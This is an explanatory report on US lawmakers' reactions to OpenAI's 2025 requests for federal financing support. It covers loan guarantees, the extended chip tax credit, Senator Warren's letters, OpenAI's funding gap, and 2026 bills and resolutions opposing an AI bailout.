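# US lawmakers' reactions to OpenAI and federal backing of AI infrastructure

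## What did OpenAI ask the federal government for?

OpenAI, the American company that makes the chatbot ChatGPT, runs its AI models on very large numbers of specialized chips in buildings called data centers. By November 2025 it had committed to spend about $1.4 trillion on computing over eight years, but it expected to end the year with annualized revenue of just over $20 billion, according to Reuters' *OpenAI discussed government loan guarantees for chip plants, not data centers* (2025). It was losing money and had no advertising or cloud business on the scale of Google's to cover the difference, so much of the construction would need outside funding.

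On November 5, 2025, OpenAI's chief financial officer, Sarah Friar, said in a public interview that a federal "backstop" could make AI chips cheaper to finance. A backstop is a promise, stated or merely expected, that the government will cover losses if a borrower or industry cannot pay. Friar withdrew the remark that night, and the White House ruled out a bailout the next morning. But OpenAI had already written twice that year to the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP) to recommend several kinds of federal support. Members of Congress wanted to know what taxpayers might owe.

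### Guarantees, tax credits and implicit backstops

A loan guarantee is a government commitment to repay a lender if the borrower defaults. The lender charges less interest because it relies on the credit of the United States rather than the company's. It will also lend a larger share of the project's value, known as the loan-to-value ratio. The owners put in the rest as equity, which absorbs losses first if the project fails.

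Suppose a company is building a $20 billion data center and wants to borrow $10 billion of the cost. The interest rates, lending limits and resale price below are assumptions chosen to keep the arithmetic simple, and the example leaves out unpaid interest and any fee the government might charge.

| | No guarantee | Full federal guarantee |
|---|---|---|
| Interest rate | 9% | 5% |
| Yearly interest on $10 billion | $900 million | $500 million |
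| Share of the project that lenders will finance | 50% | 75% |
| Most the company can borrow | $10 billion | $15 billion |
| Lenders' loss if the company defaults on $10 billion and the site sells for $4 billion | $6 billion | None |
| Taxpayers' loss in the same default | None | $6 billion |

The company saves $400 million a year in interest. It can also borrow $5 billion more against the same site, which halves what its owners have to put in. If it borrows the full $15 billion and then defaults, the taxpayers' loss grows to $11 billion.

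The guarantee need not cost the Treasury any cash when officials sign it, but it exposes taxpayers to possible losses. If the chance of default is one in ten, and a default would lose taxpayers $6 billion of the $10 billion loan, the expected loss is $600 million. Most of the interest the company saves is what lenders would have charged for bearing that risk, which taxpayers now bear instead.

A tax credit cuts a company's tax bill by a share of what it spends. The credit at issue, the Advanced Manufacturing Investment Credit (AMIC), covers 35% of investment in semiconductor manufacturing, up from 25% when Congress created it in the CHIPS and Science Act of 2022. The same law set aside $39 billion in grants and $75 billion in loans and loan guarantees, according to the investor site TipRanks, so federal guarantees for chip factories were already policy before OpenAI made its request. If Congress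 extended the credit to data centers, and the whole cost of the $20 billion site above qualified, the credit would be worth $7 billion. That is more than taxpayers lose on the $10 billion loan in the default case. They would bear that cost whether or not the company succeeded, but the government would know the amount in advance.

An implicit backstop exists when lenders believe, without a contract, that the government would rescue a borrower because its collapse would do too much damage, and so lend on easier terms. The mortgage companies Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac are the usual American example. Mike O'Rourke, a market strategist whom Duffy quoted in *Why OpenAI went into crisis PR mode Thursday*, asked whether OpenAI could end up in government conservatorship as they did. Officials can refuse an application for a guarantee much more easily than they can change what lenders expect a future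 government to do in a crisis.

### The letters of March and October 2025

OpenAI's global affairs chief, Christopher Lehane, signed both letters. In the March 13 letter, Lehane (2025) offered proposals for the AI Action Plan that the Trump administration was then preparing. Most of the letter concerned state AI laws, export controls, copyright and the government's own use of AI. On infrastructure, Lehane observed that data centers take a great deal of capital, particularly for newcomers competing with the established cloud giants. He then supported some remedies that he said the administration had already proposed:

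- investment vehicles such as a sovereign wealth fund;
- "government offtake and guarantees", which would supply the government with computing power and show markets that demand would be there (offtake is a commitment to buy a project's output);
- "tax credits, loans, and other vehicles" that the government could use to provide "credit enhancement".

In finance, credit enhancement means anything that makes a debt safer for the lender, such as a loan guarantee. Lehane mentioned it again when discussing "AI Economic Zones", where governments would speed up permits and could use tax incentives or credit enhancements to attract private capital.

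Lehane also wanted the government to use the Defense Production Act (DPA), a law that lets the president support production judged vital to national defense. Title I of the act lets the government move certain orders to the front of a supplier's queue, and Lehane proposed doing this for the turbines, transformers and switchgear that data centers need. Prioritizing orders this way puts no public money at risk, but other customers wait longer.

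The October 27 letter to Michael Kratsios, the director of OSTP, was mainly about electricity. Lehane (2025) wrote that China had added 429 gigawatts of generating capacity in 2024 while the United States had added 51, and he urged a national target of 100 gigawatts a year. The main requests for money are in the opening section, on the industrial base, where he discussed tax credits and direct financing separately.

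Lehane asked OSTP to work with Congress to extend the AMIC tax credit to the semiconductor supply chain, grid components such as transformers and the special steel inside them, AI server production, and AI data centers. He argued that this would "lower the effective cost of capital" and attract private investment.

OpenAI also asked for "grants, cost-sharing agreements, loans, or loan guarantees" for manufacturers. Lehane singled out materials in which he said China might be distorting the market, including copper, aluminum, electrical steel, rare earths and semiconductor inputs. He also listed the transformers, converters, switchgear and cables that connect power to the grid, and hoped direct funding would cut their delivery times from years to months. For the initial investments, he pointed to the Energy Department's Loan Programs Office and to Title III of the DPA, which provides for financial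 support such as loans and guarantees. The tax credit needed a vote in Congress, but Lehane thought the help for manufacturers could begin under powers the administration already held.

In the letter, he also asked for a national reserve of raw materials, federal loans for transmission lines, and faster permitting (the federal reviews and approvals that large projects need before work starts). He also proposed a "Classified Stargate", named after OpenAI's data-center program, in which private investors and government partners would build secure data centers for the government's own AI work. He did not ask the federal government to guarantee loans for commercial data centers.

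### What OpenAI and the White House said in November

Friar came much closer to asking for a federal guarantee. At the Wall Street Journal's event on November 5, she explained how hard it is to pay for a constant supply of new chips. OpenAI wants its best models on the latest hardware, but older chips are easier to finance, according to *Sam Altman says he doesn’t want the government to bail out OpenAI*. She said the company was looking to banks, private equity and perhaps government. When the interviewer, Sarah Krouse, asked what she meant, Friar spoke of "the backstop, the guarantee that allows the financing to happen". She said it would reduce the cost of the financing and raise the loan-to-value ratio, the two effects in the table above. Krouse asked whether this meant a federal backstop for chip investment, and Friar replied, "Exactly."

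In the transcript in Chat GPT Is Eating the World's *OpenAI Sarah Friar sparks firestorm in suggesting federal government “backstop”* (2025), Krouse then asked whether anything tangible was in the works with the White House. Friar answered that there was "nothing to announce" and nothing going on at the time. By her account, she was describing something OpenAI would welcome rather than a deal under way.

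She posted a correction on LinkedIn that night. She wrote that OpenAI was "not seeking a government backstop for our infrastructure commitments" and that her use of the word "backstop" had "muddied the point". She said she had meant that American strength in technology depends on industrial capacity, which the private sector and the government both have to help build.

David Sacks, President Trump's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, responded on X the next morning. "There will be no federal bailout for AI," he wrote, adding that at least five major US companies were building frontier models and that others would replace any that failed. He also doubted that anyone had asked for a bailout, according to The Blaze's *Trump tech czar slams OpenAI scheme for federal 'backstop' on spending*. A bailout is public money or special credit for a firm that is already failing. Friar had described a guarantee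 given in advance to a firm that was still growing, which Sacks's promise, read strictly, did not cover.

On November 7, US officials said the administration was not considering a financial backstop for AI companies and had no plans to, according to Bloomberg's *Trump Administration Rules Out AI Backstop Amid OpenAI Uproar* (2025). The officials spoke anonymously about internal thinking. Their statements are good evidence of the administration's position that week, but they are not binding.

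On the afternoon of November 6, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote on X, "We do not have or want government guarantees for OpenAI datacenters." He said that taxpayers should not rescue companies that make bad decisions, and that the government should not save OpenAI if it failed. He confirmed, however, that OpenAI had discussed loan guarantees with the government for building chip factories in the United States. He said OpenAI and other companies were responding to a call from the government, and that OpenAI had not formally applied. The technology site CIOL (2025) quoted him as saying that this was different from "governments guaranteeing private-benefit datacenter buildouts". Altman was also open to governments using low-cost public finance to build and own computing capacity, provided that the public kept the benefits.

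Altman's distinction between factories and data centers does not fit what Friar had said. She was talking about how OpenAI pays for chips it wants to use. A guarantee for that purpose would have protected those lending against OpenAI's own equipment, while a guarantee for a factory protects a chipmaker's lenders.

Altman also made a looser remark that bears on the implicit kind of backstop. In comments released the same week, he said that when something gets big enough, the federal government is "kind of the insurer of last resort", as past financial crises had shown, and that he expected the same for AI given the size of its economic impact. Common Dreams, a progressive news site, reported this alongside Friar's comments. In his November 6 post, Altman applied the idea to catastrophes such as a national-scale cyberattack using AI, and not to a company's commercial failure, but his original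 remark was broader. It reads as a prediction about what governments do rather than a request, though lenders can still act on it.

### Does the October letter contradict Altman's denial?

Critics soon found the October letter on OpenAI's website. The Decoder's *OpenAI faces questions over calls for government support* (2025) reported that critics including the AI commentator Gary Marcus said the letter contradicted Altman, and quoted the passage on grants, loans and loan guarantees.

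That passage is weak evidence for the charge because it concerns manufacturers and the materials and equipment they produce. Altman had already said openly that he favored public support for the chip supply chain. A federal guarantee for a transformer maker might well speed up deliveries to OpenAI's sites, but it would not make the government responsible for OpenAI's own debts if OpenAI defaulted.

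The tax request is more awkward for the company because Lehane explicitly named AI data centers in it. A tax credit is not a guarantee, so Altman's sentence is still literally true. But it would be wrong to conclude from his post that OpenAI wanted no public money for data centers. Ten days before the post, the company had asked the government to extend a tax credit, currently worth 35%, to cover them. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Asks US to Expand Chips Tax Credit to AI Data Centers* (2025) reported the request on November 7. Lehane argued that the credit would make capital cheaper, which was also half of Friar's argument for the backstop.

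The March letter is harder to reconcile with the denial than the October letter. In it, Lehane supported guarantees, loans and credit enhancement to help provide capital for data centers. "Guarantees" could mean promises to buy computing power, since Lehane paired the word with offtake, but that reading doesn't explain his support for loans and credit enhancement. In OpenAI's favor, he was endorsing ideas he attributed to the administration, for the industry as a whole, and was not applying for anything. Either the company's view had changed by November, or Altman was turning down guarantees for OpenAI while leaving them open for the industry, which is how Senator Elizabeth Warren (2026) read him.

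Altman replied to critics in a further post that OpenAI's public submission offered ideas for supporting domestic supply chains and manufacturing, and that people should not confuse this with asking for loan guarantees for OpenAI, according to Telecom Live's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman on loan guarantee controversy*. He also stressed that the proposals were for the whole sector. This is a fair answer on the loans and guarantees for manufacturers. It is less convincing on the tax credit, since a data center is not a factory and few companies planned to use as many data centers as OpenAI did. Some of the credit would have gone first to the firms that own the buildings and servers OpenAI rents, but cheaper construction for them could mean lower rents for OpenAI.

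OpenAI still needed a guarantor after the argument over federal backing. In July 2026 the chipmaker Nvidia was in talks to provide a backstop of roughly $250 billion so that OpenAI could lease a huge data-center site in southern Ohio, as Gardizy, Ramkumar and Driebusch reported in *Nvidia in Talks With OpenAI to Guarantee $250 Billion Financing* (2026). OpenAI had no investment-grade credit rating, and Nvidia's backing would let the site's developer borrow on better terms. By August Nvidia had cut the proposed initial commitment to less than $120 billion, according to Patrizio's *Nvidia scales back financing guarantee for OpenAI data center* (2026). This is the mechanism Friar described, except that Nvidia's shareholders would take the first loss in a default.

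## What did Warren and other members of Congress demand to know, and were they answered?

Senator Elizabeth Warren, a Massachusetts Democrat, wrote to the White House on November 18, 2025, thirteen days after Friar's remark, and to Altman on January 28, 2026. As ranking member of the Senate Banking Committee, she leads its minority party and can request information, but she cannot compel an answer by herself. Neither the White House nor OpenAI appears to have published a reply. Other members of Congress also commented in those weeks, but most were worried about a crash in AI investments and said little about the backstop itself.

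### Warren's letter to the White House

In her November letter to David Sacks and Michael Kratsios, Warren sought assurances that the administration would not use public money to "unduly prop up" OpenAI or other AI companies (Senate Banking Committee, 2025).

Part of Warren's concern was political, as she noted that AI executives and donors had close ties to the administration and that some had given millions of dollars toward President Trump's White House ballroom. This is weak evidence about OpenAI in particular. Robert Weissman of the watchdog group Public Citizen, a harsh critic of the company, said that its president, Greg Brockman, had attended a dinner for ballroom donors, but that nobody had reported Brockman or OpenAI as donors, according to Common Dreams.

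More broadly, Warren argued that if a company borrows enough and signs enough contracts, its failure would hurt so many lenders, suppliers and customers that the government would feel forced to rescue it. She wrote that OpenAI "may be pursuing a deliberate strategy to entangle itself" with the government and the economy to secure such a rescue.

Warren cited OpenAI's loss of $13.5 billion in the first half of 2025, more than three dollars for every dollar of revenue, its debt-backed deals, and Altman's remark that he did not care whether the company burned $500 million a year or $50 billion. These are better evidence of risk than of intent, because a company that simply expected demand for AI to soar would also lose money, borrow heavily and sign large contracts. But the danger to taxpayers is much the same either way, since an implicit backstop depends on what lenders expect, not on OpenAI's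 intent.

Warren asked Sacks and Kratsios to answer five questions by December 1:

1. What assistance, such as loan guarantees or tax credits, did they plan to give OpenAI or other AI companies?
2. Should AI companies receive the AMIC tax credit, and if so, how would the administration make sure that it supported American jobs and supply chains rather than subsidizing Big Tech?
3. Should the government use the DPA to support AI companies, and if so, how would it make sure that the money strengthened American industry?
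4. Had anyone at the White House met AI companies to discuss a federal backstop, and if so, who attended, when, and what did they discuss?
5. Had officials prepared plans for an "explicit or implicit backstop", when would they use it, and how would taxpayers share the benefits?

### Warren's letter to Altman

The January letter (Office of Senator Warren, 2026) goes into much more detail about OpenAI's business. Warren described how closely the company's partners depend on one another. OpenAI had agreed to buy $250 billion of cloud services from Microsoft, which owned about 27% of OpenAI. It had agreed to buy at least 10 gigawatts of computing power from Nvidia, partly with money that Nvidia had promised to invest in OpenAI. It had also committed $300 billion to the cloud company Oracle, and Warren quoted a press report that cast doubt on whether OpenAI could pay if Nvidia's investment fell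 through.

Warren then turned to Altman's November 6 post, in which he declined guarantees for OpenAI's data centers. She observed that he had not rejected loans and guarantees for the AI industry as a whole. She argued that OpenAI would gain a great deal if the administration adopted the industry-wide support the company had proposed, because OpenAI's commitments were so large.

This is a good argument, and Warren's figures strengthen it. She cited a Financial Times report that others had borrowed almost $100 billion to build data centers for OpenAI, while OpenAI itself carried comparatively little debt. A federal guarantee for partners such as Oracle or the smaller cloud company CoreWeave could therefore make OpenAI's computing cheaper even if OpenAI never applied for one.

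She requested answers by February 13. She asked for yearly revenue projections from 2025 to 2032, the sources of that revenue, and OpenAI's plan if its models stopped improving. She asked whether any ChatGPT subscription was profitable, and what the $200-a-month plan would have to cost to break even. She also asked how much federal loan guarantees would reduce the company's interest costs. An answer would have shown roughly how much a backstop was worth to OpenAI.

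Warren asked what OpenAI had to pay over the next twelve months, how it would find the money, and what the terms of each partnership were. Friar had said that OpenAI could pull back on investment if it needed to break even, and Warren asked whether that applied to signed deals or only to future ones. If OpenAI can get out of signed deals, it is less likely to run out of money, but partners that borrowed to build for it could be left with the losses.

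On government support, Warren asked whether OpenAI stood by its October letter, including the tax credit for data centers, and whether the credit for "AI server production" would cover purchases of chips. She also requested a list of the assistance OpenAI had sought for AI infrastructure, and the dates and participants of any talks with the government about loan guarantees for data centers and cloud computing. That last request did not cover the talks Altman had acknowledged, which were about chip factories. OpenAI could have truthfully answered that there had been no talks about data centers without giving details of the ones it did have.

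Warren described OpenAI's requests more accurately in January than she had in November. In the November letter she wrote that OpenAI wanted DPA funding that might support its own "risky investments in commercial data centers", but Lehane had proposed that money for manufacturers, including makers of grid equipment. In January she dropped that claim and quoted Lehane's request as a way to reduce the risk of "US manufacturing expansion". She also made clear that the proposed tax credit would cover the broader AI supply chain, including data centers.

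In both letters, Warren called tax credits and loan guarantees "important tools that the federal government should deploy to support critical industries". But she objected to terms under which taxpayers carry the risk while executives and investors keep the gains. In January she added that OpenAI's stock-based pay averaged $1.5 million per employee. She also asked Altman whether OpenAI would share any gains from federal support with the public. She did not say what terms she would accept, but her objection would presumably be weaker if borrowers paid a proper fee for a guarantee or gave the Treasury a share of the profits.

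### How large is the gap in OpenAI's finances?

Warren estimated that OpenAI's revenue would fall short of its spending commitments by up to $300 billion. She explained the calculation in a footnote:

| | Billions of dollars |
|---|---|
| Spending commitments through 2033 | 1,400 |
| Less revenue in 2028 | 100 |
| Less revenue from 2029 to 2033, at 200 a year | 1,000 |
| Gap | 300 |

Warren called these revenue assumptions optimistic, since they came from OpenAI's own projections. But she left out revenue before 2028, even though she had cited OpenAI's forecasts of $30 billion for 2026 and $60 billion for 2027 earlier in the letter. Including those two years reduces the gap to $210 billion. She also assumed that revenue would stop growing at $200 billion a year, which is not optimistic for a company growing this fast.

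The calculation also leaves out costs that would make the gap larger. It treats all revenue as available for computing, but OpenAI also has to pay for staff, marketing and other expenses. If, for illustration, those costs took a fifth of revenue, the gap would be about $448 billion even with the 2026 and 2027 revenue included.

If the commitments were spread evenly over eight years, they would come to $175 billion a year. On OpenAI's forecasts, revenue would fall short of that by $145 billion in 2026, $115 billion in 2027 and $75 billion in 2028, so the company would have to find $335 billion from outside before revenue overtook the commitments in 2029. The actual payments are not spread evenly, so these figures are only a guide, but they show why OpenAI depends so heavily on investors and lenders in the early years.

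The $300 billion gap is the amount OpenAI would need from outside sources. Fast-growing companies often spend more than they earn and cover the difference by selling shares or borrowing. Taxpayers would face a bill only if the government had guaranteed OpenAI's debts or chose to step in.

Warren gave OpenAI's 2025 revenue as $20 billion "annualized", which means the pace of sales late in the year projected over twelve months. TechSpot's *OpenAI made $13 billion in 2025 and lost $21 billion doing it* (2026) later reported actual revenue of $13.07 billion for the year. The technology writer Zitron (2026), in *OpenAI Losses Increased Nearly 8X in 2025, With Spending Hitting $34 Billion*, put the year's loss at around $38.5 billion, based on audited documents that the Financial Times verified. TechSpot's $21 billion loss equals spending of $34 billion less $13 billion of revenue, so the rest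 of the larger loss must come from items outside ordinary operations.

Revenue then grew quickly. It was $5.7 billion in the first quarter of 2026, according to figures OpenAI gave its shareholders, summarized in *烧钱与营收同步三倍增长，OpenAI Q1财务数据凸显AI盈利困局* (龙, 2026). By the third quarter it had reached $10 billion, according to *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen* (Dina, 2026). At that pace, OpenAI should meet or beat the $30 billion forecast that Warren cited for 2026.

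Its losses grew too. Dina (2026), in *OpenAI expects $45bn cash burn, says ‘enterprise run rate doubled’*, reported on December 2 that the Financial Times put OpenAI's operating loss at $13.5 billion in a single quarter. The Information's *OpenAI Expects Cash Burn to Surge to $45 Billion This Year* (2026) reported that the company was on track to use up $45 billion in cash in 2026 and another $40 billion in 2027. OpenAI had earlier forecast $25 billion and $57 billion for those years, according to 龙. The two-year total has barely changed, from $82 billion to $85 billion, but OpenAI needs much more of it in 2026.

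OpenAI held more than $73 billion in cash and securities at the end of March 2026, after a large fundraising round. But at the end of 2025 it had reportedly committed to buy an estimated $665 billion of computing from cloud providers by 2030, most of which did not appear on its balance sheet. That figure is not a direct substitute for the $1.4 trillion in Warren's calculation, because it covers fewer years and only cloud providers.

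### Did the White House or OpenAI reply?

The White House had not responded to the November letter almost two months after the deadline, according to *Warren Presses OpenAI CEO on Spending Commitments and Bailout Requests*, a January 29, 2026 press release from Senator Warren's office. FedScoop's *Warren wants Trump White House to promise it won’t bail out OpenAI* reported that the White House also gave no comment when the letter came out, and that an OpenAI spokesperson referred the outlet to Altman's November 6 post.

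There is also no known reply from OpenAI to the January letter, and no known later reply from the White House. Either may have answered Warren privately.

Earlier public statements had partly answered Warren's fifth question to the White House, about plans for a backstop. Sacks had ruled out a bailout, and unnamed officials had told Bloomberg on November 7 that a backstop was not under consideration. Those statements did not address meetings, the tax credit or the DPA. Altman's post confirmed that OpenAI had discussed guarantees for chip factories, but he did not say when or with whom, or whether OpenAI still wanted the tax credit for data centers.

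Warren was still trying to question the administration the following summer. In a letter to Tim Scott, the Banking Committee's Republican chairman, she welcomed his decision to hold a hearing on AI but urged him to hold another with officials including the Treasury and Commerce secretaries, according to the Senate Banking Committee's *Warren Presses Banking Chairman Scott to Hold Additional AI Hearing* (2026).

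### What did other members say?

Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, a New York Democrat, opposed a bailout at a House hearing on the same day that Warren wrote to the White House. "Should this bubble pop, we should not be entertaining a bailout," she said, according to Common Dreams. She used "bubble" to mean that investors had pushed AI companies' prices far above what the business could justify, and she warned of "2008-style threats to economic stability". She argued that the government should not rescue these companies while ordinary Americans were being denied healthcare and food assistance.

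The Oversight and Investigations Subcommittee of the House Energy and Commerce Committee called the hearing to examine the risks and benefits of AI chatbots, according to the notice in House Energy and Commerce Committee Democrats' *Hearing on "Innovation with Integrity"* (2025). Ocasio-Cortez connected this topic to finance by arguing that companies under pressure to turn a profit would exploit what people confide to chatbots.

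Ocasio-Cortez ruled out a rescue after a crash, while Warren asked about support of any kind, including guarantees given in advance. Ocasio-Cortez did not address guarantees in these remarks, and a member who opposes every bailout could still vote for a loan guarantee.

Senator Ron Wyden, an Oregon Democrat, was less absolute. He told Quartz that the industry needed "vigorous oversight" and that he was "not signing off until we have that in place ahead of time". Quartz interpreted this as a condition for any rescue, which would mean he had not ruled one out.

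Two groups of House Democrats asked about the financial system more broadly. Representative Suhas Subramanyam of Virginia asked the Federal Reserve and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates financial markets, to investigate a possible AI bubble and explain how the government could prepare. His letter was published on November 18 (Office of Representative Subramanyam, 2025), but it was dated October 31, so it cannot have been a reaction to Friar's remarks. He was worried about abandoned data centers in his district and about retirement savings, since seven technology companies made up 35% of the value of the S&P 500 stock index. The Federal Reserve told FedScoop it planned to respond, and the SEC declined to comment.

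On November 20, Representative Bill Foster of Illinois and 21 other House Democrats wrote to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent as chair of the Financial Stability Oversight Council (FSOC), the regulators who watch for threats to the whole financial system. They asked FSOC to study what would happen if AI-related assets quickly lost value, and to brief them within 90 days. Foster had told Punchbowl (*House Dems prep AI warning to FSOC*, 2025) that "several trillion dollars" of assets were mispriced, which he compared with the mispricing of real estate before the 2008 crisis.

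In the letter, which the Office of Representative Foster (2025) published, the group cited a Princeton analysis that companies may be spreading the cost of AI hardware over five or six years when its realistic useful life may be one to three. If that is right, a lender that seized chips from a borrower in default could find them worth very little. The group did not mention a backstop, but under a federal guarantee, that loss would fall on taxpayers.

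Republicans said much less. Business Insider's *Washington is still catching up with the AI bubble debate* reports that Senator Ted Cruz of Texas, who chairs the Senate Commerce Committee, acknowledged that there would be "economic challenges" but thought it more important that America beat China in the race. Senator Josh Hawley of Missouri dismissed the question of a bubble and said that Congress should focus on the effect on working people. Neither was talking about the backstop. No statement on it by a Republican member from November or December 2025 has come to light, but that is not evidence of either support or opposition.

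Two other Democrats, however, Senator Brian Schatz of Hawaii and Representative Ro Khanna of California, told Business Insider that they did not know whether there was a bubble.

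## What have lawmakers proposed to prevent a bailout or change its terms?

In 2026, Democrats in Congress moved from asking about a bailout to drafting measures against one. Two senators wrote a bill to make financial companies disclose how much they stand to lose on AI. House progressives wrote a resolution against rescuing AI companies that fail. Other politicians want the public to own part of the industry, so that taxpayers gain if it succeeds. None of these proposals had become law by early December 2026, and the bill and the resolution both expire when the current Congress ends in January.

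### Making lenders disclose their exposure

On January 22, 2026, Warren and three other Democratic senators, Richard Blumenthal of Connecticut, Chris Van Hollen of Maryland and Tina Smith of Minnesota, wrote to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. They asked FSOC, which he chairs, to open a formal investigation into the debt behind AI data centers. They also wanted the Office of Financial Research (OFR), the Treasury office that gathers data for FSOC, to use its legal power to make lenders hand over figures.

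AI companies used to pay for data centers mostly out of profits or by selling shares, but they now borrow much more. The senators cited estimates that the industry would spend nearly $3 trillion on data centers by 2028, including $1.4 trillion of its own money. They expected the rest to come from outside:

| Source of outside money | Billions of dollars |
|---|---|
| Private credit funds | 800 |
| Private equity and other sources | 350 |
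| Bonds and other traditional debt | 200 |
| Securities backed by loans, leases or property | 150 |
| Total | 1,500 |

The senators put the gap at $1.6 trillion, apparently because they rounded total spending up. Private credit funds, the largest source, lend money they raise from investors such as insurers and pension funds, and disclose much less than banks do.

Some of the borrowing is also hard to see in the technology companies' accounts. Meta set up a separate legal entity for its Hyperion data center with Blue Owl Capital, a private credit firm. The entity raised nearly $30 billion, mostly debt, and will own the data center. It will use rent from Meta to repay investors, but the debt does not appear on Meta's balance sheet.

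The senators thought trouble would probably start with "neoclouds", smaller companies such as CoreWeave that borrow to build data centers and rent out the computing power. If an AI company stopped paying its bills, a neocloud might be unable to repay its lenders. Private credit funds would take losses, and so would the insurers and pension funds that invest in them. Banks would lose money on their own loans to the sector. Investors might then rush to withdraw money from other funds that held AI debt, forcing those funds to sell assets at low prices. Banks with losses would lend less, including to businesses with no connection to AI.

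Investors already considered neoclouds risky. In November 2025, insuring $10 million of CoreWeave's debt against default cost around $640,000 a year, while the same cover for Microsoft cost about $34,000 in early December. These prices are good evidence that CoreWeave might default, but they don't show whether a default would spread. That depends on how much each lender is owed and how much it has itself borrowed. The senators' best argument for collecting these figures is that nobody outside those firms has all of them.

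Their evidence on revenue now looks weaker. They compared $400 billion of AI construction in 2025 with perhaps $60 billion of revenue that year, but a data center earns money over several years, and revenue has since jumped. Dayen (2026), in *House Progressives Throw Down a Marker*, reported that revenue at Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, rose 1,300% to $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026. But Dayen also put Anthropic's planned obligations over the next decade at between $518 billion and $807 billion, depending on the method of counting, and as much as 80% of that cannot be canceled. Most of it is for future cloud services and chips, so it is not debt in the usual sense, but suppliers may have borrowed because they expect these payments.

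The senators gave Bessent until February 13 to confirm an investigation. The Treasury did not do so, according to the Senate Banking Committee's press release, *Warren and Blumenthal Introduce the AI Bubble Transparency Act* (2026). Warren and Blumenthal introduced the *AI Bubble Transparency Act* (2026), S. 4743, on June 10 and announced it the next day. The bill would require the Treasury to investigate. The Senate referred it to the Banking Committee.

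Within 180 days of the bill becoming law, OFR's director would have to order "all financial companies", including banks, insurers and private credit funds, to report their loans to, and shareholdings in, chipmakers, data centers, cloud providers and AI developers. AI companies would not have to report anything themselves. For each loan, lenders would give the size, interest rate, length and collateral, as well as the borrower's revenue, profit and total debt, including debt kept off its balance sheet. A lender to Meta's Hyperion venture would therefore have to report an exposure that is easy to miss in Meta's accounts.

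Warren and Blumenthal would allow, but not require, the director to exempt small financial companies, including banks with less than $10 billion in assets, and any financial company with less than $500 million of AI exposure. That would spare small lenders a lot of paperwork, but regulators could miss $40 billion of exposure if 100 funds each had $400 million at stake.

Within a year of the bill becoming law, FSOC would have to publish a report on how a fall in the value of AI investments could threaten the financial system, and recommend ways to reduce the danger. OFR would send the unredacted data to the chairs and ranking members of the two congressional committees that oversee banking.

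The bill's main weakness is that it requires disclosure but does not settle who pays. FSOC could recommend that banks hold more capital against AI loans, for example, but the bill would not let it require this, and nothing in the text forbids a rescue. The timetable is also slow, since the public report might not appear until early 2028 if the bill passed in early 2027. Naming the weakest points could also lead investors to pull out of them, although regulators can limit that risk by publishing totals instead of individual companies' figures. On balance, the bill looks worthwhile, because a government that cannot tell which failures would spread is more likely to rescue everyone.

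### Refusing a rescue in advance

Representatives Greg Casar of Texas and Maxine Waters of California introduced a resolution against bailouts on October 29, 2026. Eleven other House Democrats joined them, according to the Congressional Progressive Caucus' *Reps. Casar, Waters Lead Democratic Resolution Opposing A.I. Bubble Bailout* (2026). Casar chairs the caucus, and Waters is the top Democrat on the House Financial Services Committee. "A.I. companies that fail should go bankrupt," Casar said.

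The resolution, H.Res. 1642, would declare the House's opposition to using public money to keep insolvent AI companies out of bankruptcy. The rescue tools Casar named were emergency loans from the Federal Reserve, the Treasury's Exchange Stabilization Fund, direct injections of capital and debt guarantees. He also wanted executives who took excessive risks or broke the law to pay penalties and give up what they had bought with their gains, including any "survival bunkers".

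The sponsors would instead spend public money on people hurt by a crash. *‘Let Them Fail’* (Manríquez, 2026) lists job creation, support for state and local payrolls, unemployment insurance, and help with food and housing. The sponsors also want "automatic stabilizers", payments that begin in a downturn without a new vote. Congress would still have to pass separate laws to provide any of this.

Casar wanted failed AI companies to go through ordinary bankruptcy, but with a process that put pension and retirement funds first. That would be hard to do because ordinary bankruptcy generally pays lenders with collateral first and shareholders last. A pension fund that owned shares in a failed AI company would be among the last to be paid, unless Congress changed the rules or made up the fund's losses with public money.

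The resolution is nonbinding and would not change any law, so it would not need a Senate vote or the president's signature. It also does not rule out most of what OpenAI asked for in 2025, since a member could vote for it and still support tax credits or loan guarantees for healthy companies. If a company with a guarantee later failed, the government would have to pay the lender even if the House had adopted the resolution.

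### What could the government do without a new vote?

Officials could use some of the tools on Casar's list without going back to Congress. Section 13(3) of the Federal Reserve Act lets the Fed lend beyond ordinary banks in "unusual and exigent circumstances". At least five members of its board must normally agree, and so must the Treasury secretary. The Treasury secretary can also use the Exchange Stabilization Fund with the president's approval, mainly to keep exchange rates stable. In 2008 the Treasury used it to guarantee money market funds, which many savers treat like bank accounts.

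After the 2008 crisis, Congress tightened several of these powers, mostly through the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010:

| Tool | Does it need a new vote in Congress? | Main limits |
|---|---|---|
| Section 13(3) lending | No | Must be open to a broad group; no insolvent borrowers; enough collateral to protect taxpayers from losses |
| Exchange Stabilization Fund | No | Must fit the fund's legal purpose; limited money; a 2008 law restricts new guarantees for money market funds |
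| Guarantees of bank debt by the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) | Yes, for a broad crisis program | Solvent banks and their holding companies only |
| Injections of capital like those of 2008 | Yes | The 2008 program's power to make new investments ended in 2010 |

The Fed could not lend to OpenAI alone to save it from bankruptcy, because its rules require a lending program to be open to at least five borrowers. But it could help AI companies indirectly. In 2020 it bought corporate bonds and lent to investors who held securities backed by loans. If it did the same for data-center debt during a crash, the debt's price would rise and AI companies could borrow more easily.

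The Treasury can also support more lending by combining the two powers. In 2020 it used the fund to absorb the first losses on some of the Fed's lending programs. If the Fed lent ten dollars for each dollar of protection, $10 billion from the fund would support $100 billion of loans. Lawyers could dispute whether rescuing an industry fits the fund's purpose, but a court might not settle the matter until after the crisis.

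### Should Congress rule out rescues early?

The argument for refusing a bailout in advance is that lenders who count on an implicit backstop will lend too much, which makes a crash more likely and more expensive. To prevent this, the refusal has to come before the borrowing. In *No Bailouts for Big Tech Billionaires*, a report for the anti-monopoly Open Markets Institute, Sherer also urged policymakers to prepare now for companies' demands. Members who have already taken a public position may find it easier to resist lobbying during a panic.

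But lenders may not believe a nonbinding resolution against a bailout, because lawmakers could easily abandon it. On September 29, 2008, the House voted down a $700 billion rescue for the financial system. Stocks fell by almost 9% that day, and the House approved a revised version four days later. Some members who had opposed a bailout in principle changed their minds when they saw what refusing it might do.

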